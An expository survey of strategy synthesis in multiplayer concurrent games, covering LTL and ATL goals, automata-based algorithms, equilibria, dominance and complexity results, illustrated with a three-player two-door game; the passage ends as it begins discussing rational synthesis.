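# Strategy synthesis for coalitions in multiplayer games with temporal-logic goals

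## What are the games, the goals and the coalitions?

Strategy synthesis is the task of computing a strategy from a description of a system and a goal. The strategy picks the system's next action in every situation so that the system achieves the goal. Strategy synthesis belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs, and uses game theory to model interaction. Its oldest form has two players with opposite aims. Bruyère (2017), in *Computer aided synthesis*, gives the example of an autopilot, which controls the speed of a plane but not the weather. A correct autopilot is a strategy that achieves its goal whatever the weather does.

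That form is too pessimistic for a shared network, where users run software for their own purposes, which only sometimes conflict. In the multiplayer form, every player has a goal, and groups of players, called coalitions, can choose their strategies jointly. A player may represent a robot, a program, a company or a person. Mathematically, each player requires only a set of actions and a goal, and phrases such as "player 2 wants" are shorthand for that goal.

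### Concurrent games

The usual model is the concurrent game, in which all players act at once. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, build it from these parts, the last of which they add when they come to goals:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
- for each player and each state, a non-empty set of available actions;
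- a transition function, which takes a state and a joint action (one action from each player) and returns the next state;
- a labelling function, which attaches to each state the atomic propositions that are true there.

In each round, every player chooses an available action without seeing the others' choices, and the transition function determines the next state. Play continues forever and produces a run, which is an infinite sequence of states. A history is a finite initial part of a run.

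The transition function needs an entry for every state and every joint action. If each of n players has k actions, that makes kⁿ entries per state, so ten players with two actions each need 1,024. The size of the game therefore grows exponentially with the number of players, and an algorithm that is "polynomial in the size of the game" can still take time exponential in the number of players.

The running example is the two-door game, which has three players. In every round, each player can push or wait. Player 1 needs to get through two doors, each of which takes two people to open. Player 2 can help at the first door and player 3 at the second.

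| State | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (initial) | none | s1 if players 1 and 2 both push, otherwise s0 |
| s1 | a | s2 if players 1 and 3 both push, otherwise s1 |
| s2 (final) | b | s2 |

Players 1 and 3 want the run to reach a state labelled b, and player 2 wants it to reach a state labelled a. A run that stays at s0 forever satisfies none of the goals, and a run that reaches s1 and stays there satisfies only player 2's. A run that reaches s2 satisfies all three, because every path to s2 passes through s1.

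Much of the literature works with turn-based games, a simpler special case. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) defines a game as turn-based if at most one player has more than one available action in any given state. That player owns the state. Instead of joint actions, one can then picture a token on a graph, which the owner of the current state moves along an edge of their choice.

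Because the two-door game is not turn-based, players who see only the states cannot always tell who deviated from an agreed plan. If players 1 and 2 agree to push but the play stays at s0, player 3 cannot tell which of them failed to push. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) analyses concurrent games by tracking a set of suspects, the players who may have deviated. In a turn-based game, this set shrinks to the owner of the state as soon as somebody deviates, which makes the analysis much easier.

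### Strategies and memory

A strategy for a player is a function that takes any history and returns one of the player's available actions. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. Since nothing in the game is random, a profile determines a single run.

The histories in this definition are sequences of states, so a player does not see who took which action. Gutierrez and colleagues note that strategies that also depend on past actions are more powerful, because one can work out the states from the actions but not the other way round. They use sequences of states because most of the literature does.

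An algorithm represents a strategy as a finite-state machine, because a table with an entry for every history would be infinite. The machine has a set of internal states, including an initial state, and an output function that assigns an action to each internal state. A second function takes the current internal state and the new state of the game and returns the next internal state.

Take player 1 in the two-door game, with the plan of pushing at the first door, resting for one round once it opens, and then pushing again. A machine with three internal states can carry this out:

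1. In q0 it outputs "push", and it stays in q0 while the game is at s0.
2. When the game reaches s1, it moves to q1 and outputs "wait".
3. After that round it moves to q2, and outputs "push" from then on.

If players 2 and 3 push in every round, the run is s0 s1 s1 s2 s2 s2 and so on.

Gutierrez and colleagues point out that for goals in the temporal logic described below, no player needs a strategy more powerful than a finite-state machine. The game and the machines together have only finitely many configurations, so some configuration must recur, and the play repeats from there. The run is therefore a finite path followed by a cycle, which Bruyère calls a lasso, and an algorithm can inspect it completely.

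A memoryless strategy is simpler still, since it depends only on the current state of the game. Player 1's plan above is not memoryless, as it prescribes different actions at s1 in different rounds. Memoryless strategies are enough for only some kinds of goal. For example, a robot that starts in a corridor with a printer at one end and a bin at the other cannot visit both using a memoryless strategy, because it would turn the same way every time it returned to the corridor.

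Papers differ slightly in their vocabulary and in how they count memory. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (2026) calls strategies "pure" if they don't use randomness, "memoryless" or "stationary" if they depend only on the current state, and "positional" if they are both pure and memoryless. In Brice's *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a machine reads the game's current state before it outputs a move, so a memoryless strategy needs one internal state. In the machines of Gutierrez and colleagues, the output depends only on the internal state, so the same strategy may need as many internal states as the game has states.

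Most work on temporal goals keeps to pure strategies, with good reason. Brice cites a result of Ummels and Wojtczak on games in which players maximise their long-run average reward. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete for pure strategies, but undecidable if players may randomise.

### Goals in linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas describe runs. They start from atomic propositions such as a and b, and combine them with the ordinary connectives and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"):

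φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The other connectives and the operators F ("eventually") and G ("always") are abbreviations. A formula is true or false at each position of a run, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position.

| Formula | When it is true at a position |
|---|---|
| p | p is a label of the state at that position |
| X φ | φ is true at the next position |
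| φ U ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position before that, starting now |
| F φ (for "true U φ") | φ is true now or at some later position |
| G φ (for ¬F¬φ) | φ is true now and at every later position |

On the run s0 s1 s1 s2 s2 …, the formulas F b and X a are true. The formula a U b is false, because the run starts in s0, where neither a nor b holds. X(a U b) is true, because from the second position on, a holds until b does. Operators can nest, and their order matters. G F a requires a to hold infinitely often, whereas F G a requires a to hold at every position from some point on.

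In this notation, the goals of the two-door game are F b for player 1, F a for player 2 and F b for player 3. Gutierrez and colleagues divide the players into the winners of a run, whose goals it satisfies, and the losers. A player prefers any run that satisfies their goal to any run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent, so for players 1 and 3, reaching b in the third round is as good as reaching it in the thousandth.

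Once a play reaches a state labelled b, F b is true however the play continues. The history up to that point is a good prefix for F b, which means that every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula. G ¬b has no good prefix, because b might still occur later.

Syntactically co-safe LTL (scLTL) is the part of LTL in which every satisfying run has a good prefix. Yilmaz, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Dynamic Coalitions in Games on Graphs with Preferences over Temporal Goals*, use it for all their players' goals. Its grammar is

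φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Negation may appear only in front of an atomic proposition. This restriction allows F but rules out G, because defining G requires a negation in front of F. The fragment can therefore express tasks that end, such as "fetch the parcel and then go to the door", but not duties that never end, such as "always stay off the stairs".

*A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives a rule for recognising a good prefix for each operator. A prefix is good for p if p holds in its first state, for φ ∧ ψ if it is good for both parts, and for φ ∨ ψ if it is good for at least one of them. It is good for X φ if the prefix without its first state is good for φ. For φ U ψ, some later part of the prefix must be good for ψ, and φ must hold until that part begins. The rule for "or" is slightly stricter than the definition of a good prefix. For example, X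 p ∨ X ¬p is true on every run, so a single state is already a good prefix, but neither half is settled until the second state. The rules may therefore recognise success a little late, but they still recognise it eventually.

### From a formula to an automaton, and to a product game

A goal such as "first a, then b" depends on the past of a play as well as its current state. Algorithms therefore translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress toward the goal. For scLTL, a deterministic finite automaton is enough. It reads the labels of the play one state at a time and accepts once it reaches an accepting state.

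Take the formula F(a ∧ F b), which requires a state with label a and then, at the same moment or later, one with label b. Müller and Sickert (2017), in *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata*, translate a formula of the same shape by rewriting it after each step into whatever remains to be satisfied:

- At the start, all of F(a ∧ F b) remains. If the run shows neither label, or only b, nothing changes.
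- If the run shows a without b, what remains is F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). The second half implies the first, so this amounts to F b.
- If the run then shows b, nothing remains, and the formula has become "true".

Each distinct remainder is one state of the automaton, so there are three: q0 for the whole formula, q1 for F b, and q2 for "true". Reading a state with both labels takes the automaton directly from q0 to q2. The state q2 is accepting, and the automaton never leaves it.

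Each state of the product game is a pair (s, q) of a game state and an automaton state. When a joint action takes the game from s to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and moves from q to q′, so the product moves to (s′, q′). The two-door game and this formula give nine pairs, but a play can reach only (s0, q0), (s1, q1) and (s2, q2). The automaton adds no reachable states here because the doors already enforce the order.

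The automaton state would add information if the building also had a passage straight from s0 to s2. A play that took the passage would end at (s2, q0), while one that used both doors would end at (s2, q2). The game is in state s2 in both cases, but only the second play has satisfied the formula.

In the product, the temporal goal becomes a reachability goal, which is to visit some pair whose second part is accepting. A coalition that plays against everyone else can therefore use textbook algorithms for reachability. A memoryless strategy on the product is a finite-memory strategy on the original game, with the automaton as its memory. Following several goals at once requires an automaton for each, and the numbers of states multiply.

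The automaton that the translation produces can be very large. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) cites a doubly exponential bound for LTLf, a closely related logic that describes finite sequences. A formula of length n may lead to an automaton with about 2^(2ⁿ) states. This is the worst case, and typical formulas give far smaller automata. Müller and Sickert ran their tool, Delag, on 94 formulas from the literature, and 87 of the resulting automata had at most ten states.

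Full LTL needs more than an automaton on finite words, because goals like G F a have no good prefixes. The automaton for such a goal reads the whole infinite run, and whether it accepts depends on which states it visits infinitely often. A common choice is the parity condition, which gives every state a number and accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

The choice of acceptance condition can greatly affect the size of the automaton. For a formula that combines eight conditions of the forms F G and G F, Müller and Sickert obtained an automaton with one state and an eight-part acceptance condition, while a standard tool, ltl2tgba, produced one with 21,889 states.

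### Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect equilibrium and dominance

When players have their own goals, we need a criterion for what they might reasonably do. One such criterion is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. With LTL goals, a player who already wins has nothing to gain, so it is enough to check that no losing player could win by changing strategy alone.

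Brice illustrates this with two people who decide, one after the other, whether to sign a document, and who both earn money if and only if both sign. There is a Nash equilibrium in which both sign, and another in which neither ever signs, since one signature alone earns nothing.

The second equilibrium is odd because it assumes that the second person would refuse to sign even after the first had signed, which would only hurt the second person. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur when the players follow those strategies. Refusing is not a best reply once the first person has signed, so only the profile in which both sign is subgame-perfect.

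Threats of this kind are often encoded in a strategy's memory. Bruyère describes a turn-based game in which player 1 starts at v0 and can either stop at v2 or move to v1, where player 2 can either stop at v3 or return to v0. Player 1 prefers stopping at v3, then stopping at v2, then cycling between v0 and v1 forever. Player 2 prefers cycling forever, then stopping at v3, then stopping at v2.

Suppose that player 1 moves to v1 the first time and stops at v2 if player 2 ever comes back, while player 2 always stops at v3. Bruyère shows that this is a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 stops at v3 because coming back would lead to v2, which is worse for player 2. But the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. If player 2 did come back once, player 1 would do better to move to v1 again, because player 2 would then stop at v3.

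Neither kind of equilibrium has to exist. For example, in a game where two players choose heads or tails at the same time, one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Whichever pure strategies they use, the loser could have won by choosing the other side, so this concurrent game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

Dominance compares two strategies of the same player without assuming what the other players will do. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) defines one strategy as dominating another if it does at least as well against every combination of strategies the other players could choose, and strictly better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

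Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, give a small example. Player 1 chooses between A and B, and player 2 between C and D. Player 1 gets 0 from playing A against C and 1 from playing A against D, but gets 1 from B against either, so B dominates A. If player 2 expects player 1 to see this, player 2 can rule out A and choose D, the better response to B. Repeating such steps is called iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

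Yilmaz and colleagues define dominance by comparing only the least preferred outcomes that two strategies can lead to, so "admissible" has a different meaning in their paper.

### What the complexity classes mean

Most results in the field place a decision problem in a complexity class. Each class in the table contains those above it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other.

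| Class | What the problems have in common | What a user can expect |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time | Large games are within reach |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Finding a solution may take long, but checking one does not |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | A counterexample is quick to check, but ruling them all out may take long |
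| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them with a polynomial amount of memory | The computation fits into memory but may run for a very long time |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in exponential time | In the worst case, only small inputs are feasible |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in doubly exponential time | In the worst case, even short formulas are out of reach |
| 3EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in triply exponential time | An algorithm exists, but its bound gives no practical assurance |

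Even the first few added exponentials make a large difference. For an input of size 5, 2ⁿ is 32, 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4.3 billion, and 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) has more than a billion digits.

The complete problems of a class are the hardest ones it contains, in the sense that one can efficiently translate any problem in the class into each of them. A problem that is complete for EXPTIME or a larger class has no polynomial-time algorithm, because EXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than P. For NP-complete problems, this holds only if P and NP differ, which is believed but not proven.

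Small changes to a game can change a problem's complexity class. One such problem is deciding whether a turn-based game has a Nash equilibrium in which chosen players win and others lose. Brice lists it as solvable in polynomial time if every player's goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, and as NP-complete for parity goals. For concurrent games with parity goals, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* puts the problem in a class that is probably larger than NP. Algorithms in that class run in polynomial time but may send one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems.

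Brice warns that completeness results give only a partial view of practical difficulty, since people often run exponential-time algorithms with success. Difficulty also depends on which part of the input is large. When a coalition plays for an scLTL goal against everyone else, the doubly exponential growth comes from translating the formula. For a fixed formula, the product of the game and the translated formula grows only in proportion to the size of the game, so a short goal on a large game can be easy.

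### Three questions about coalitions

A coalition can force a goal if its members have a joint strategy that achieves it whatever the other players do. The logic ATL, which *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) interprets over concurrent games, can express this. In the two-door game, for example, the formula ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b means that players 1 and 3 have a joint strategy that ensures F b, even if player 2 tries to prevent it. Only the coalition's goal appears in the formula, and the other players' goals do not affect whether it is true.

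When players are self-interested, the goals of all players matter, because a strategy profile is useful only if the players are willing to follow it. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can benefit by deviating alone. The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, whatever the other players do.

In both questions so far, the coalition is given and stays the same for the whole play. A third question is who joins whom, and when. A dynamic coalition can change its membership from one round to the next, so someone has to decide who proposes a partnership and on what terms a player accepts. The rules of the two-door game call for such changes, since player 1 needs player 2 at the first door and player 3 at the second.

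## When can a fixed coalition guarantee its goal against everyone else?

If players 1 and 3 of the two-door game know nothing about player 2's intentions, they can count on reaching b only if ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b is true. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman devised the logics ATL and ATL* to express such guarantees. Their paper, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, gives algorithms that find the states where a formula is true. When a formula about a coalition is true, such an algorithm can also produce the coalition's strategy.

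### What the formulas mean

An LTL formula is true or false on a run, whereas an ATL formula is true or false at a state. The grammar of ATL is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)

where C is any set of players, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(true U φ). In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a coalition. ATL* drops this restriction and has two kinds of formula, one for states (φ) and one for runs (ψ):

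φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

For example, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F grant) means that player 1 can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants occur infinitely often, a property that no ATL formula expresses.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true at a state s if there are strategies, one for each member of C, such that every run from s that can occur under them satisfies ψ. The coalition commits to its strategies first, and these must work against every strategy of the players outside C.

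Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a weaker statement, that the coalition has a successful reply to each strategy of the outsiders. In heads or tails, for example, the player who wants the choices to match has a reply to each of the opponent's strategies, but no single strategy that works against all of them. The weaker statement amounts to ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩¬ψ, which means that the set D of outsiders has no strategy that prevents ψ. In turn-based games the two statements are equivalent, so either the coalition can force ψ or the outsiders can force ¬ψ. In a concurrent game, it may be that neither side can force its goal.

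If C is empty, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that every run satisfies ψ, and if C contains all the players, it means that some run does. Older branching-time logics such as CTL can express only these two extreme cases. Alur and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a shared-memory protocol in which no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The original CTL specification required only that all the processors together could give a processor access, whereas the ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do.

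### From many players to two

Since the members of a coalition choose their strategies jointly and pursue the same formula, an algorithm can treat them as one player. It can treat the outsiders as a single opponent, who wins if the formula is false. Each round of the concurrent game then becomes two moves of a turn-based game:

1. At state s, the coalition picks a joint action α for its members, and the play moves to an intermediate position (s, α).
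2. The opponent picks actions for all the outsiders, and the play moves to the next state of the original game.

The new game is about as large as the transition table of the old one.

In this version the opponent sees α before answering. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, explains that this makes no difference because the outsiders' strategies are quantified after the coalition's, so they can already be chosen to fit the coalition's strategy, including the action α it prescribes after each history. The argument fails if players may randomise. In heads or tails, a player who tosses a coin wins half the time against an opponent who chooses simultaneously, but never against one who sees the coin first.

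Merging the outsiders into a single opponent also lets them coordinate perfectly, even if they cannot communicate. This makes the opponent about as strong as possible.

### Computing the winning states

The algorithm is based on one operation, the controllable predecessor. For a coalition C and a set of states W, Pre(C, W) is the set of states at which C has a joint action that leads into W whatever the outsiders do. In the two-door game, Pre({1,3}, {s2}) contains s1, because players 1 and 3 can open the second door by themselves. It also contains s2, because the play never leaves s2, but not s0, because no single round leads from s0 to s2.

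To find the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Let W be the set of states where φ is true.
2. Compute Pre(C, W). For each state in it that is not yet in W, record a joint action that forces the play into W, and then add the state to W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Each repetition except the last adds at least one state to W, so the loop must end. From a state added in the third pass, the recorded action leads to a state that was already in W before that pass, so a coalition that follows the recorded actions reaches φ within three rounds. From a state outside the final W, the outsiders can answer every joint action of the coalition in a way that keeps the play outside W. They can do this forever, so the coalition cannot force φ from there.

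These are the results for the two-door game:

| Coalition and goal | W at the start | First pass adds | Second pass adds | Can it force the goal from s0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, F a | s1 | s0 | nothing | yes |
| {1,2}, F b | s2 | nothing | (finished) | no |
| {1,3}, F b | s2 | s1 | nothing | no |
| {1,2,3}, F b | s2 | s1 | s0 | yes |

Players 1 and 2 can force a by both pushing at s0. They cannot force b, because player 3 can keep the second door shut. Players 1 and 3 can force b once the first door is open, but they cannot open it without player 2. For all three players together, the recorded actions form a memoryless strategy in which players 1 and 2 push at s0 and players 1 and 3 push at s1.

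For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ, the algorithm starts with all the states where φ is true and removes those at which the coalition cannot keep the play inside the set. For example, if the coalition is player 2 alone and the goal is G ¬b, the set starts as {s0, s1}. The algorithm removes s1 because players 1 and 3 can move on from there without player 2. It keeps s0 because player 2 can wait there forever. Player 2 can therefore prevent b at the start, but not after the first door opens. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U χ), the algorithm works as it does for F χ, except that it adds only states where φ is true.

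A formula may contain other coalition formulas. The algorithm evaluates the innermost ones first and treats the results as new labels. In ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b, for example, the inner formula is true at s1 and s2, and players 1 and 2 can force the play from s0 to s1, so the whole formula is true at s0. Neither coalition can force b from s0 by itself. The formula is still true because player 1 may choose a new strategy at s1 and work with player 3 from then on.

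For a game with m entries in its transition table and a formula of length ℓ, the computation takes time proportional to m·ℓ. Alur and colleagues prove that the problem is among the hardest in P, even for one fixed formula. The linear bound applies only when the table is written out in full. If a few Boolean variables describe the states, the table can be exponentially larger than the description, and computing even one controllable predecessor may take polynomial space or more.

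### Goals in full LTL

For co-safe goals, the same backward computation on the product game is enough. For the rest of LTL, Najib sets out a standard route that works for any coalition:

1. Merge the players into a coalition and an opponent, as above.
2. Translate the goal ψ into a deterministic parity automaton.
3. Build the product of the game and the automaton, and let the automaton read one label per round. If it also read a label at the intermediate positions, X p would refer to the middle of the current round.
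4. Solve the resulting parity game, which means finding the positions from which the coalition can satisfy the automaton's parity condition.
5. Read off a strategy. Whoever wins a parity game can win it with a memoryless strategy, so the coalition only has to keep track of the automaton's state.

Step 4 is easiest to see for G F a. The algorithm first computes the states from which the coalition can force a visit to a. It then discards any a-state from which the coalition cannot force the play back into that set, and repeats with the remaining a-states. When it has no more a-states to discard, the coalition can force infinitely many visits to a from every remaining state. General parity conditions require nested loops of this kind, with up to one level for each number in the condition.

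The memory in step 5 is sometimes necessary. Suppose all three players in the two-door game want the play to spend at least two rounds at s1 before it reaches b, which is the goal F(a ∧ X(a ∧ X b)). With memoryless strategies, players 1 and 3 either push as soon as they get to s1, which is too early, or never push together there. A machine that counts one round of waiting achieves the goal.

The cost of this route comes mostly from step 2. For a goal of length n, the automaton can have a number of states that is doubly exponential in n, and its condition can use a singly exponential number of different values. Typical parity-game algorithms take time on the order of the number of positions raised to the number of values. This sounds like a third exponential, but it is not, because

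(2^(2^(an)))^(2^(bn)) = 2^(2^((a+b)n))

and the result is still doubly exponential.

The automaton is so large because it has to be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton is enough to check that every run of a system satisfies an LTL formula, and the check needs only polynomial memory. A coalition has to act before it knows how the play will continue, so its automaton must be in a single state after every history. Making the automaton deterministic adds the second exponential to its size.

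No other method can avoid this in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Alur and colleagues prove this by a reduction from LTL realizability, which was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard. Realizability is the question of whether a system that exchanges signals with its environment can satisfy a formula whatever signals the environment sends. In ATL*, this becomes checking ⟨⟨system⟩⟩ψ on a game where the two sides take turns to set the signals. The game in the reduction has a fixed size, so the difficulty comes entirely from the formula. If the formula's length is bounded instead, the problem is in P. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool that uses automata to check ATL* formulas.

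The problem becomes easier if we restrict the coalition's strategies or its goals. If the coalition may use only memoryless strategies, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can guess an action for each state and then check all the runs that remain. However, this restriction can change the answer, as the example with two rounds at s1 shows. The goals can instead be restricted to the fragment GR(1), which contains goals of the form "if each of these conditions holds infinitely often, then each of those does too". With m conditions before the "then" and k after it, a deterministic automaton needs only about m·k states and three values in its parity condition.

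### What the players know when they act

Everything so far assumes that each player sees the current state but not the actions others are about to take. The algorithms require that players see the whole state. If they see only part of it, Alur and colleagues show that model checking is undecidable in general, even for ATL.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) attaches an order of moves to each coalition. In every round, the players choose in this order, and each sees the choices already made that round. With the order (a, b, c), the formula ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X win means that player b can ensure a win in the next state after seeing a's choice but not c's.

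One example is a three-player version of heads or tails. Player b wins if b's choice matches a's, and player c's choice makes no difference. Under the ordinary ATL reading, b cannot force a win. If the players choose in the order (a, b, c), b can copy a and always win. Moving later never weakens a coalition, because a member who sees more can always ignore the extra information. Fixing the order also rules out cases where neither side can force its goal, so for any property of the next state, either the coalition can force it or the outsiders can force its negation.

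For a game with an explicit transition table, checking such formulas still takes polynomial time, and memoryless strategies still suffice, where "memoryless" means that a player's action depends on the current state and the earlier choices in the same round. With a compact description of the transitions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Newman and colleagues prove the hardness by turning each variable of a quantified Boolean formula into a player who chooses 0 or 1. The players for "there exists" variables form the coalition, and the players for "for all" variables are the outsiders. Each switch between members and outsiders in the order of moves corresponds to a switch of quantifier, and their complexity bound rises with the number of switches.

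Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) drop the usual assumption that players know how many of them there are, which might not hold in a fleet of drones or a sensor network. The environment secretly picks a number k, and only players 1 to k take part. Each player sees the states the play visits but cannot communicate with the others. The coalition needs a strategy for each potential player, and together these strategies must keep the play within a set of safe states, whatever k is.

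In one example, all players must choose action a at a critical state if there are at least two of them, but a lone player must choose b there. The players can win if, in the first round, player 2 chooses b and everyone else chooses a. A lone player then passes through a different state on the way to the critical state, so the players can tell from the history which case applies. If player 1 instead chooses b and the others choose a, the play can reach the critical state without the players learning which case applies, and they may lose. Their opening move must therefore provide information as well as keep them safe. No memoryless strategy wins this game, because the right action at the critical state depends on the route taken to it.

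To decide whether a safe strategy exists, Bertrand and colleagues unfold the game into a tree and stop each branch when a state repeats or the play becomes unsafe. When a state repeats, the players can do what they did on the first visit, so a finite tree is enough. The tree can be exponentially large, and the method uses exponential space, but the problem is only known to be PSPACE-hard. If a safe strategy exists, then one exists that uses at most exponential memory, and some games require that much. In one family of such games, the route shows which of the first n prime numbers divide k, and the players have to remember all the answers.

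### Guaranteeing a long-run average as well

A strategy that achieves a temporal goal may be wasteful, because a goal such as "keep the system safe" puts no limit on energy use. Najib therefore gives each state a numerical weight and extends the coalition operator to require that the long-run average weight per round be at or above a threshold. If states have several weights, there can be several thresholds.

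One strategy has to meet both requirements, so checking them separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose a single player chooses once between two states and then stays there forever. The first state has label p and weight 0, and the second has no label and weight 1. The player can either keep p true forever or secure an average weight of 1, but not both.

Najib's main example has two robots that carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay. They have to choose the same bay, and both bays need service infinitely often. Other traffic may block the aisle, which delays the delivery by one round. A delivery adds 4 to the score of its bay, and each delay subtracts 1 from both scores. If the robots alternate between the bays and the aisle is blocked every time, each score rises by 2 every six rounds, an average of 1/3 per round. No strategy guarantees a higher average for both bays. The robots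 need two memory states to remember which bay they served last.

With thresholds on the average of one weight, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*. With several weights, it is still 2EXPTIME-complete if strategies are restricted to finite memory, but for unrestricted strategies it is not known whether the problem is decidable.

A coalition that can win a game with only an LTL goal can do so with a finite-state machine, but it may need infinite memory if it must also achieve a given average weight. Consider a game with two states, one with label p and weight 0 and the other with weight 1, where a single player may stay or switch in each round. The player wants to visit p infinitely often and still achieve an average of 1. The player can do this by staying away from p for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on, because the visits become ever rarer. A finite-state machine eventually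 repeats a cycle, which must contain p to meet the LTL goal, so its average is below 1. Such a machine can achieve any threshold below 1, but it needs at least b/2 internal states for a threshold of 1 − 1/b.

### Are the outsiders really hostile?

A guarantee against hostile outsiders does not depend on what the outsiders want, so it still holds if the model is wrong about their goals, if one of them breaks down or if they collude. It also carries over to larger systems. Alur and colleagues point out that a component that can force F φ by itself can still do so as part of a composite system. If φ is merely possible for the component, adding other components may make it impossible.

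However, the assumption rejects outcomes that everyone wants. From s0 in the two-door game, only the coalition of all three players can force b, since each of them can keep some door shut. But b satisfies all three goals. Player 2 could stop players 1 and 3 only by waiting at the first door forever, and would then never reach a. Player 3 could stop players 1 and 2 only by giving up b, which is player 3's own goal.

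If we change player 2's goal to G ¬b, player 2 has a reason to block the door. No ATL* formula changes its truth value, because the logic ignores the players' goals. In both versions of the game, ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b is false and ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩F b is true. The first formula underestimates what players 1 and 3 can expect to achieve when player 2 is friendly, since it allows for player 2 opposing them, while the second relies on player 2's cooperation even when player 2 is hostile. ATL* cannot express whether to expect player 2 to cooperate.

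With numerical payoffs, one can measure how pessimistic the assumption is. The alternating robots are guaranteed an average of 1/3 for each bay, and get exactly that if the aisle is blocked whenever possible. If the aisle is always clear, the same strategy earns an average of 1. Gutierrez and colleagues, who study groups that break away from an agreement, similarly object that a worst-case test requires the group's plan to succeed even against actions that the remaining players would not rationally choose.

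*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) brings rationality into the logic by giving each player a ranking of runs and defining a coalition operator in which members may use only undominated strategies. Dominance here is strict, meaning that one strategy dominates another if it leads to a better run whatever strategies the other players choose. Suppose two vehicles at a crossing each want to cross without a collision. Going first is not dominated, since the other vehicle may wait. But once the other vehicle has crossed, going dominates waiting forever.

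Unlike the pessimism, which concerns the outsiders, this restriction applies to the coalition, so it can only reduce what the coalition can guarantee. It changes nothing at s0 in the two-door game. When a player either wins or loses, one strategy can be better than another against all opposition only if it always wins and the other always loses, and no player can win alone from s0. The operator makes a difference when players rank outcomes more finely. Li and colleagues translate their logic into ordinary ATL with only polynomial growth, if the players' preferences are stable over time. They use the translation to settle the complexity of satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in at least one game. Their model-checking algorithm covers a restricted class of preferences, which they call short-sighted.

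Another approach, taken by Alur and colleagues, is to restrict the outsiders with fairness constraints, which exclude runs in which a player ignores an available action forever. In their example, a train needs a controller's permission to enter a crossing. Without these constraints, the train cannot guarantee entry, because the controller may refuse every request. Under strong fairness, a controller that receives infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many, so a train that keeps asking gets in. Weak fairness requires this only if a request is pending without interruption from some point on. The controller can therefore still keep the train out by refusing each request at once, since the train then has to ask again. Checking ATL formulas takes polynomial time under weak fairness and is PSPACE-complete under strong fairness.

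In the two-door game, players 1 and 3 could force b if we assumed that player 2 pushes sooner or later, because player 1 could then push in every round until the first door opens. This assumption is reasonable if player 2 wants a but not if player 2 wants G ¬b, and in ATL the modeller has to know this. Rational synthesis instead derives expectations about the other players' behaviour from their goals.

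## How is a strategy synthesised when the other players have goals of their own?

A system can sometimes achieve more among self-interested players than among hostile ones, because it can make its behaviour depend on theirs. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) illustrates this with two agents who share files. Each wants to download infinitely often, and can download only while the other uploads. If we design one of the agents, we cannot guarantee that it achieves its goal against a hostile partner, because the partner could never upload. But our agent can upload in the first round and then copy what the partner did in the previous round. The partner can then download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, which lets our agent download infinitely often too.

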